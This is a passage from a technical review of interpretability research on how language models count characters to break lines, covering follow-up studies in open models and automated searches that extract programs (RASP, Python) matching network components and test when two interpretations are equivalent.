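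The researchers tested the plane that separates these averages on real text. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning that in 91% of random pairs, a place where a newline belongs scored higher than a place where it doesn't. A perfect test would have an AUC of 1, and guessing would have an AUC of 0.5. Some errors occur because Haiku doesn't always predict the next word correctly, and others because the test uses only three dimensions.

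Haiku seems to base the decision mainly on its most likely next word. A more thorough method would add up the probabilities of all the words that are too long to fit and give the total to the newline. The researchers tested for this by comparing Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines. The two differed too much for Haiku to be using this method.

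### How the network obtains the count

The first line of the program, "count the characters", describes the most complicated mechanism in the study. Haiku's embeddings (the initial vectors for tokens) already contain the token lengths. Several attention heads use these lengths to make rough estimates of the count, and the model combines the estimates rather than adding up the lengths one by one, as a program would.

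For example, one head in layer 0 attends only to the last newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the most recent four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, the line so far is probably short, so the head's output favours a count of about 16, which is four tokens at the average length of four characters. Once it stops attending to the newline, its output favours a larger count, adjusted if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. Other heads switch at different points. Together, five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

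Each layer-0 head moves the residual stream roughly along a straight ray, and the curve appears only when the heads' outputs are added. Layer-1 heads use this first estimate of the character count to produce a more precise one. "Add up the token lengths" describes the result well, but an accurate program for the steps would have to list when each head switches its attention and what it adds.

### Interventions and the "@@" illusion

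To check that Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions it occupies in one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline, and ablating the same number of random directions did much less damage. They then changed the apparent count in the "aluminum" example by replacing the average vector for the true count with the average vector for another count, at the last two tokens before the missing word and in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether Haiku predicted a newline. The same kind of replacement worked for the characters remaining, where the curve has two dimensions.

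These experiments are good evidence that the model uses the curve, but they don't test a formula for it. The researchers inserted averages measured from the model, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark inserted values calculated from their helix. The researchers also tested each step separately and did not run the whole chain as a program in place of the network, so the study has no single score for how faithful the whole description is.

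Understanding the counting heads also helped the researchers find an unusual failure. In other kinds of text, the heads sometimes attend to the characters "@@", which mark sections in lists of changes to computer code, where it can make sense to start counting somewhere other than the newline. The researchers therefore inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it as well as to the previous newline, and the insertion disrupted Haiku's prediction of a newline, which originally had a probability of 0.79.

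The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most lowered the newline's probability only moderately, and it usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs lowered it much more, including ">>", "}}" and "||", and most of these also occur in code or as separators. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower the probability more. The three-line program doesn't predict any of this, since it treats "@@" as two characters like any other pair. The failure is part of the residue, and the researchers found it by studying particular heads rather than by compressing the mechanism further.

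### Many interactions or one rotation

A boundary head's comparison has two correct descriptions. In terms of features, the head attends to a newline when certain pairs of features are active. In one case, the strongest pair was "the current count is 35 to 50" and "the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long". These pairs resemble the range rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic neurons. With ten features for the count and about ten for the width, each head has up to 100 pairs, each with a strength. In geometric terms, the head rotates one curve by a fixed offset.

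This report's own rough calculation, which assumes ten width features, compares the lengths of the two descriptions for a set of three heads. The feature description needs 300 strengths at 16 bits each, or 4,800 bits. The geometric description needs 21 bits for three offsets and 48 bits for the strengths of the three circles, or 69 bits. Both must also specify where the quantities lie in the residual stream, which takes ten directions per quantity for the features and six for the curve. The real rotation is only approximate, so an accurate geometric description would need some corrections. It would still be much shorter, and it saves far more bits than defining a new primitive adds, because all the boundary heads reuse the definition.

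Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the feature description a "complexity tax", because features can describe a computation truthfully but break it into so many pieces that it looks more complicated than it is. They regard any true and understandable account as an achievement, and value features partly because an automatic method can find them.

They also claim that the two views are dual descriptions of the same object. Apart from small reconstruction errors, the activities of the ten features and the position on the curve determine each other. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into similar ranges, which suggests that the division is not arbitrary. However, some features split into several that covered the same counts but responded to different line widths.

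The duality supports the narrow-vocabulary reading for the comparison between count and width. A researcher restricted to rules like "if this range and that range, then attend" would have reported a long table, and the primitive "rotate" replaces most of it. Gurnee and colleagues expect that geometric structures in models will generally have both kinds of description, but their evidence is a few quantities that vary smoothly by nature. A long list of features for irony or legal liability, say, may not correspond to any simple curve.

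### What the study leaves unexplained

Gurnee and colleagues could fit the curve because they already knew the important variable was the character count. They could calculate the count for every token, sort the model's internal values by it and plot the averages. They say this approach becomes difficult with complex concepts that are hard to parametrise, and that it takes a lot of researchers' time.

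Although the researchers knew the task, they made little progress at first with probes and patching, because they hadn't separated the character count from the line width and didn't expect to find the width only at newlines. The features helped them find where to look. But dozens of features seemed vaguely related to newlines, and the researchers could tell them apart only after testing them on text with controlled line widths. They describe the result as an existence proof rather than a general recipe.

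Several parts of the computation still have no description. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how Haiku combines the lengths of earlier lines into one estimate of the width. It might take the longest line so far, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines. They also can't explain how the model handles a next word made of several tokens, which is longer than its first token. They didn't study how it deals with uncertainty about its own count, or with documents whose line width changes. They described the choice of the next word using only features, so the short geometric account covers only the parts that concern lengths and positions.

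Line-breaking may also be an unusually easy case. The researchers chose a task that is common in training text and that even very small models can do, and they suggest this may be why the mechanism is so tidy.

### Reproductions in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for similar curves in models they can inspect. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested models released between 2019 and 2025 on 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how often each model predicted a newline in the right place, the layer where a linear probe read the count best, and how much of the variance among the average vectors lay in three dimensions. For GPT-2 and Gemma 3, the table gives the range of accuracies across the family.

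| Model | Newline accuracy | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |

Most of the models have a smooth curve on which the counts appear in order. Three dimensions hold nearly all of its variance, whereas Haiku's curve needed six for 95%. The count is easiest to read in layer 3 or later, while Haiku's curve is already clear in the first two layers. Size doesn't explain which models succeed, since Pythia-410m did far better than the much larger GPT-2-XL. T-Tech suggests that the amount of formatted text in the training data matters more.

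The probe scores are weak evidence that these models use the curve. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher score than Pythia-410m but places newlines correctly only about half as often. Gemma-3-4B has a low score, though it belongs to a family that does the task well. T-Tech describes the probe evidence as correlational. Every line also had the same width, so the character count determined the number of characters remaining, and the probes can't show which of the two a model represents.

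T-Tech also measured how quickly the curve turns in its two main dimensions. In Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, a full turn takes about 155 positions, close to the 150-character width of the lines. This match might be a property of the models. It might also come from the analysis, because principal components of any smoothly changing sequence often look like waves that fit its length. Repeating the test at several line widths would help distinguish these explanations.

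In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) asked whether other ordered quantities have the same geometry. They studied bracket nesting depth, code indentation, table positions and number size in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. More than 90% of the variance for bracket depth and table columns lay in one dimension, while indentation needed two or three dimensions. Number size needed four or five and showed no clear order.

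The bracket result only loosely resembles Haiku's curve. In Gemma-2-2B, the vectors for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction and only depth 0 stands apart, so the one dimension may mostly separate having no open brackets from having some. On new examples, probes identified the depth only 53% to 57% of the time.

Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each attention head rearranges the distances between values, on a scale where 0 means the pattern of distances doesn't change. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and between 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models, although probes read indentation equally well in all three. The high-scoring Qwen heads kept indentation levels in order, as Haiku's boundary heads do with counts. For the size of numbers, Qwen's heads also had high scores but scrambled the order, so a large rearrangement isn't necessarily a useful rotation.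 The study's patching experiments measured only whether a probe could still read the quantity, not whether the model's output changed. Neither study has therefore confirmed Haiku's full mechanism, with its offset rotations and their effect on the output, in an open model.

### Finding manifolds without knowing the variable

Gurnee and colleagues called for methods that find such curves automatically. One partial solution comes from Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, whose method needs to be told the variable but not the shape. Instead of predicting a fixed quantity $z$, such as a year, from the model's internal values $x$, Modell's probe searches for functions of the quantity that are easy to predict, by choosing $f$, $w$ and $b$ to minimise

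$$\sum_i \left(f(z_i) - w^\top x_i - b\right)^2$$

with penalties that keep $f$ smooth and the weights small, and with the variance of $f$ fixed so that it can't simply be zero. After finding one function, it looks for another that is unrelated to the first, and the functions together give the shape of the curve. Modell applied this to the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books in Llama 2-7B, a 2023 model. Moving the model's internal values along the resulting curve changed the release years it gave. The method would have saved some of the work in the line-breaking study, but someone would still have had to think of counting characters.

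In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) group tokens whose internal values lie close together in dense regions and treat each region as a concept, without specifying any variable in advance. In a typical layer, about 45% of tokens belonged to some group. The researchers use the groups to compare layers and models and don't look for a quantity that varies within a group, so their method doesn't produce anything like a curve of character counts.

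The closest attempt so far is by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, who look for sets of features that cover the same manifold. Features for different days of the week, for example, rarely fire together, because a word usually refers to only one day. Their directions needn't be similar either, so grouping features by direction can miss the connection. Bhalla and colleagues instead record whether each feature $i$ is active ($s_i = 1$) or not ($s_i = -1$), and fit the model

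$$p(s) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\right)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires on its own. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly features $i$ and $j$ fire together or exclude each other, after controlling for the other features. Features with strong couplings, whether positive or negative, may belong to the same manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues applied this method to Llama 3.1-8B, a 2024 model. It recovered groups of features for temperature, colour and political bias that they had already found by other means, and found a new group for the degree of measurement error in scientific writing. But they describe the method as an unreliable workaround, because many features respond to several things at once, which makes the couplings less clear. The features they studied also divided manifolds less neatly than Haiku's ten counting features,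 and many partly redundant features covered each manifold. The complexity tax may therefore be higher for other concepts than for character counts.

After finding the right group of features, someone still has to read the texts that activate them to work out what quantity they represent, and then find out what later layers do with it. In the line-breaking study, recognising that the heads rotate the curve made the description much shorter, but none of these methods searches for operations such as this rotation.

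## Automated searches for programs that match network components

A program search looks for the operations a network performs, while methods for finding manifolds leave that step to the researcher. Researchers choose a network, specify the basic operations a program can use, have a computer search for the program that best matches the network or one of its parts, and measure what the program leaves unexplained. This is the most direct test of the two readings, but a failed search is harder to interpret than a successful one because the set of basic operations may be incomplete, the search may have missed a good program, or no short program may exist.

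### Programs from small recurrent networks

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks on 62 simple tasks and automatically extracted a correct Python program for 32 of them. For each task, their method looks for the smallest network that does it perfectly, then records the network's internal numbers on many inputs. These numbers often form tight clusters. For example, a network that adds binary numbers has four clusters, one for each combination of the output bit and the carry bit. The method labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers, turning the network into a table of the next state for every state and input.

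Finally, it searches for a short formula that produces the table. Formulas for whole numbers could use addition, subtraction, multiplication, remainders and six operations that take a single number. The program for binary addition adds column by column and carries, as taught in school.

The choice of coordinates greatly affected how simple the extracted program was. The method was applied to a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, and it first extracted a program that updates five variables using constants such as 190, 480 and 472. After Michaud and colleagues rewrote the network's internal numbers in simpler coordinates, the program stored the last five numbers and added them up.

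Some searches failed because noise put a few wrong entries in the table, although a person could still have recognised the formula. Others failed because the method allowed only a limited number of distinct states and the network used a continuous quantity, as in finding the most common number in a list. The method found a program for addition modulo 3 but none for moduli from 4 to 8, even though its operations included remainders. The networks for the larger moduli may have arranged the numbers on a circle instead of the grid of whole numbers that the method looks for.

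Another approach is to train networks that are readable from the start. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Friedman and colleagues (2023) restricted transformers to discrete choices during training, so that each trained network corresponds exactly to a program. Zhang and colleagues propose a variant that stores separate numbers instead of a shared residual stream. Each of its small MLPs typically reads only two of these numbers. The variant can handle continuous quantities, which the method for recurrent networks could not. But its success doesn't show that the earlier failed searches would have succeeded with a continuous data type, because these are new networks with a new design.

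### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from small, standard transformers. The programs are in their version of RASP, a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. "Select" scores pairs of positions, "aggregate" averages information using those scores, an element-wise operation changes the values at one position, as an MLP does, and "project" turns values into logits.

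Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer like GPT-2 can be translated exactly into this language if a fixed rescaling can replace its layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream by an amount that depends on the stream itself. The exact translation can be very long. For two networks that find the most frequent character in a string, it was 56 lines for the one-layer network and about 16 million lines for the four-layer network. After they removed everything that hardly affected the output, both programs shrank to the same three lines, which count the characters and predict the most frequent one.

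A search counted as successful if the program matched all the network's outputs on at least 90% of inputs. The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. In the main experiments, at least one network still worked on the longer inputs for eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks. The method found programs for all eight and for none of the other three. It was also tried on 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by rules, such as balanced brackets). It succeeded on nine of the 14 whose networks still worked on longer inputs, and on none of the other three. Some failures are unsurprising. For example, the network for binary addition got only half of even the short problems right.

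These programs are longer than their line counts suggest, because many lines contain a table of learned numbers. Ready-made primitives replaced only 34% of "select" operations, 30% of "project" operations and 19% of MLP operations. In the program for sorting, one table scores pairs of 150 possible numbers, so it has 22,500 entries, or 360,000 bits at 16 bits each. The table follows a simple pattern, favouring the smallest number above the current one, so a primitive for "next larger number" might replace most of it.

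### Python programs for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) applied program search to BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B, language models released between 2018 and 2024 with at most about 3 billion weights. Their programs predict attention patterns. An attention pattern is a table with a row and a column for every token. Each row shows how a head divides its attention among the tokens, and the numbers in it add up to 1.

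The researchers recorded each head's patterns on simple children's stories and kept the strongest 2.5% of the weights. They put a summary into a prompt, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote Python functions that take a sentence and return a predicted pattern. The functions could use standard tools for numbers and grammar, and the prompt suggested looking for patterns based on position, syntax or both. Claude then revised the best function once, after seeing examples of good and bad matches.

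The resulting library contains 1,664 programs, one for each head in the four models. Building it took fewer than 4,000 attempts and cost about $150. The abstract reports fewer than 1,000 programs, perhaps because many are not the best match for any head.

Hayes and colleagues score a program by how far its predicted pattern overlaps with the real one. If token $q$ really gives token $k$ a share $r_{qk}$ of its attention, and the program predicts a share $p_{qk}$, then

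$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{q,k}\min(r_{qk},\,p_{qk})}{\sum_{q,k}\max(r_{qk},\,p_{qk})}$$

Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token and 20% to the previous one, while the program predicts 100% for the first token. The smaller of the two values for each token add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. Because every row of attention weights adds up to 1, an overlap of 79% means the program puts about 12% of the attention on the wrong tokens.

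In the main text, the best program in the library has a mean overlap of 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3.2-3B. An appendix table gives lower figures for GPT-2 small (61%) and TinyLlama (67%). Hayes and colleagues also mention a mean overlap of up to 99%, which can only apply to the best-matched heads.

Many of the high-scoring programs are very simple. In GPT-2's early layers, the most common type attends mainly to the first token, while syntax-based programs are more common in the middle layers. BERT's heads are the hardest to match, and most have a low overlap. Unlike the other three models, BERT can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and the researchers suspect this makes its patterns more complex. Across the models, a substantial share of heads have an overlap below 60%. These poorly matched heads are more common in the early layers of GPT-2 but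 are scattered throughout Llama.

Hayes and colleagues tested whether the programs capture what the heads do for the model by replacing real patterns with predicted ones, starting with the best-matched heads. They measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Replacing the patterns in a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by an average of 16% in the best case. When they gave heads programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads replaced.

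Comparing program replacement with deleting the heads is a more demanding test, because a head that does little can be replaced by almost anything harmless. In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing heads with programs did less damage than deleting them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted. The researchers think many of the first heads replaced are attention sinks, which attend to the first token and contribute almost nothing.

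They also report that programs can replace 30% to 40% of a model's heads without significantly lowering its scores on six multiple-choice tests. This is weak evidence for the programs in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, because deleting the same heads worked about as well until roughly half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama were gone. Each test also had only 200 questions per model, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and small losses would be hard to detect.

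The programs are much shorter than the weights they replace. Claude wrote about 900 tokens per attempt, or roughly 29,000 bits of text, while the weights that determine one head's pattern in GPT-2 small take up about 1.6 million bits. This comparison is a rough estimate made for this report, and it leaves out the grammar tools. Those tools rely on a trained network, so a program that calls them uses a primitive with a very long definition.

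### Why attention patterns are easier than MLPs

An attention program takes text and returns a table over the same tokens, so people can read both its input and its output. An MLP reads from and writes to the residual stream, which in GPT-J is 4,096 unlabeled numbers per token. Before searching for a program that matches an MLP, researchers have to decide which quantities the program should take and return. In arithmetic, those might be digits, ranges or angles, and the choice largely determines how long the program will be.

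A program that predicts where a head attends also covers only part of what the head does, because the head's own weights still determine what information it copies from there. Hayes and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they say that their method can almost completely capture the role of up to 30% to 40% of heads.

A program can match a network component's behavior perfectly without following the same steps. For example, a Python function could predict where Haiku's boundary heads attend by counting characters. It would use no curve or rotation, so it would miss the mechanism that Gurnee and colleagues found.

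### Distinguishing the causes of a failed search

To test whether a primitive is missing, researchers can add it and repeat the search on the same network with the same effort. If the new primitive removes more bits from the residue than its definition adds, the old set was too narrow. They should also try an irrelevant primitive of similar size as a control, because any addition gives the search more ways to fit the network.

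None of these searches includes this full comparison, but Huang and colleagues come close. On all five languages where the search failed even though the network handled longer inputs, the match fell below 90% when a fixed rescaling replaced layer normalisation. Their programming language evidently lacked an operation those networks needed. They then restored the original normalisation in the networks on which the fixed rescaling had failed, and tried again to remove connections. Most of these networks still needed a large share of their connections, so the missing operation was usually not the only obstacle. This test counted connections between components but didn't produce programs.

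Researchers can check whether the search is too weak by running it on a network that contains a known program. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues (2023), turns RASP programs into transformer weights for this kind of test. A search that can't find the program in a compiled network is clearly too weak, but one that finds it could still fail on trained networks, which may be less tidy.

Another check is to improve the search and leave everything else unchanged. When Hayes and colleagues also tested each TinyLlama head against programs written for other heads, the mean overlap rose from 28% to 67%, and the best program came from another head in 99.9% of cases. The network and the primitives were the same, so most of the apparent residue was due to the weak search rather than a lack of good short programs.

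Python can express any computation, so a matching program exists even for the heads that are still matched badly. The experiment doesn't show whether those heads' patterns depend on properties that need long definitions in Python or whether Claude missed a short program.

Only an exhaustive search of a fixed set of primitives can give direct evidence that no short program exists. Huang and colleagues rely on an earlier conjecture that transformers keep working on longer inputs when the task has a short RASP program. They measured performance on longer inputs separately, so the link between that performance and successful decompilation is better evidence than failed decompilations alone.

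Whether a network handles longer inputs doesn't exactly predict whether the method finds a program for it. Each task had ten networks, trained from different random starting weights. On a task with three interleaved majority votes, the method found programs for two networks that failed on longer inputs. On a copying task, all ten networks handled longer inputs, but the method found programs for only seven. It also succeeded on brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed on those nested up to 3 deep. The network for depth 3 might use a more complicated procedure, but its task is no harder to describe than the others.

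A program may also fail to match a network because the network makes erratic mistakes. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but mostly failed on the longest ones, and required the program to match them only on the short inputs. Three of the networks could then be simplified enough to decompile, but simplified versions of the other three still matched almost none of their outputs. For those three, the difficulty lay in how the networks got the right answers. They could usefully be compared with a network trained to memorise random labels, which almost certainly has no description much shorter than a table of inputs and labels. If lengthening the program improved the match as slowly for a network that resisted decompiling as for the memorising one, that would be evidence that no short program exists for it.

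### When two programs count as the same explanation

Repeated searches can produce different programs for networks that do the same task. Huang and colleagues decompiled seven networks that do a copying task and found four programs. Some differences between programs may be minor, such as a different order of steps, while others may reflect different algorithms. Networks with different connections can also yield the same program. Huang and colleagues extracted a single program from ten networks that find the most frequent character, although those networks used seven different sets of connections.

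Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They also offer a test that doesn't require writing the interpretations down. They make altered copies of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task, then check whether a network's internal values are more similar to those of its own altered copy or of the other network, allowing for any linear transformation between them. The score is 1 if the two outcomes are equally common and 0 if the network's own copy is always more similar.

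The test was tried on networks that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. There were 100 networks for each of six programs, four that sort the numbers and two that use counting to detect duplicates. Networks with the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the test also detects partial similarity.

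They then applied it to sentences like the one about John and Mary, using GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion weights. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. The results suggest that researchers could sometimes explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one.

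Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's general next-word prediction with its identification of parts of speech and got a score of 0.48, slightly higher than the average for the sorting programs. Both tasks used the same network, so some of that similarity may come from shared internal values that have little to do with a common algorithm.

Sun and Toneva define equivalence relative to a chosen level of detail, because they found that a definition without one gives absurd results. The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza therefore also depends on the level chosen, since the two may both match a description in terms of approximate cosets and still differ in more detailed steps. Equivalence also does not depend on an interpretation's length, so two networks could share an interpretation that is too long for anyone to read.
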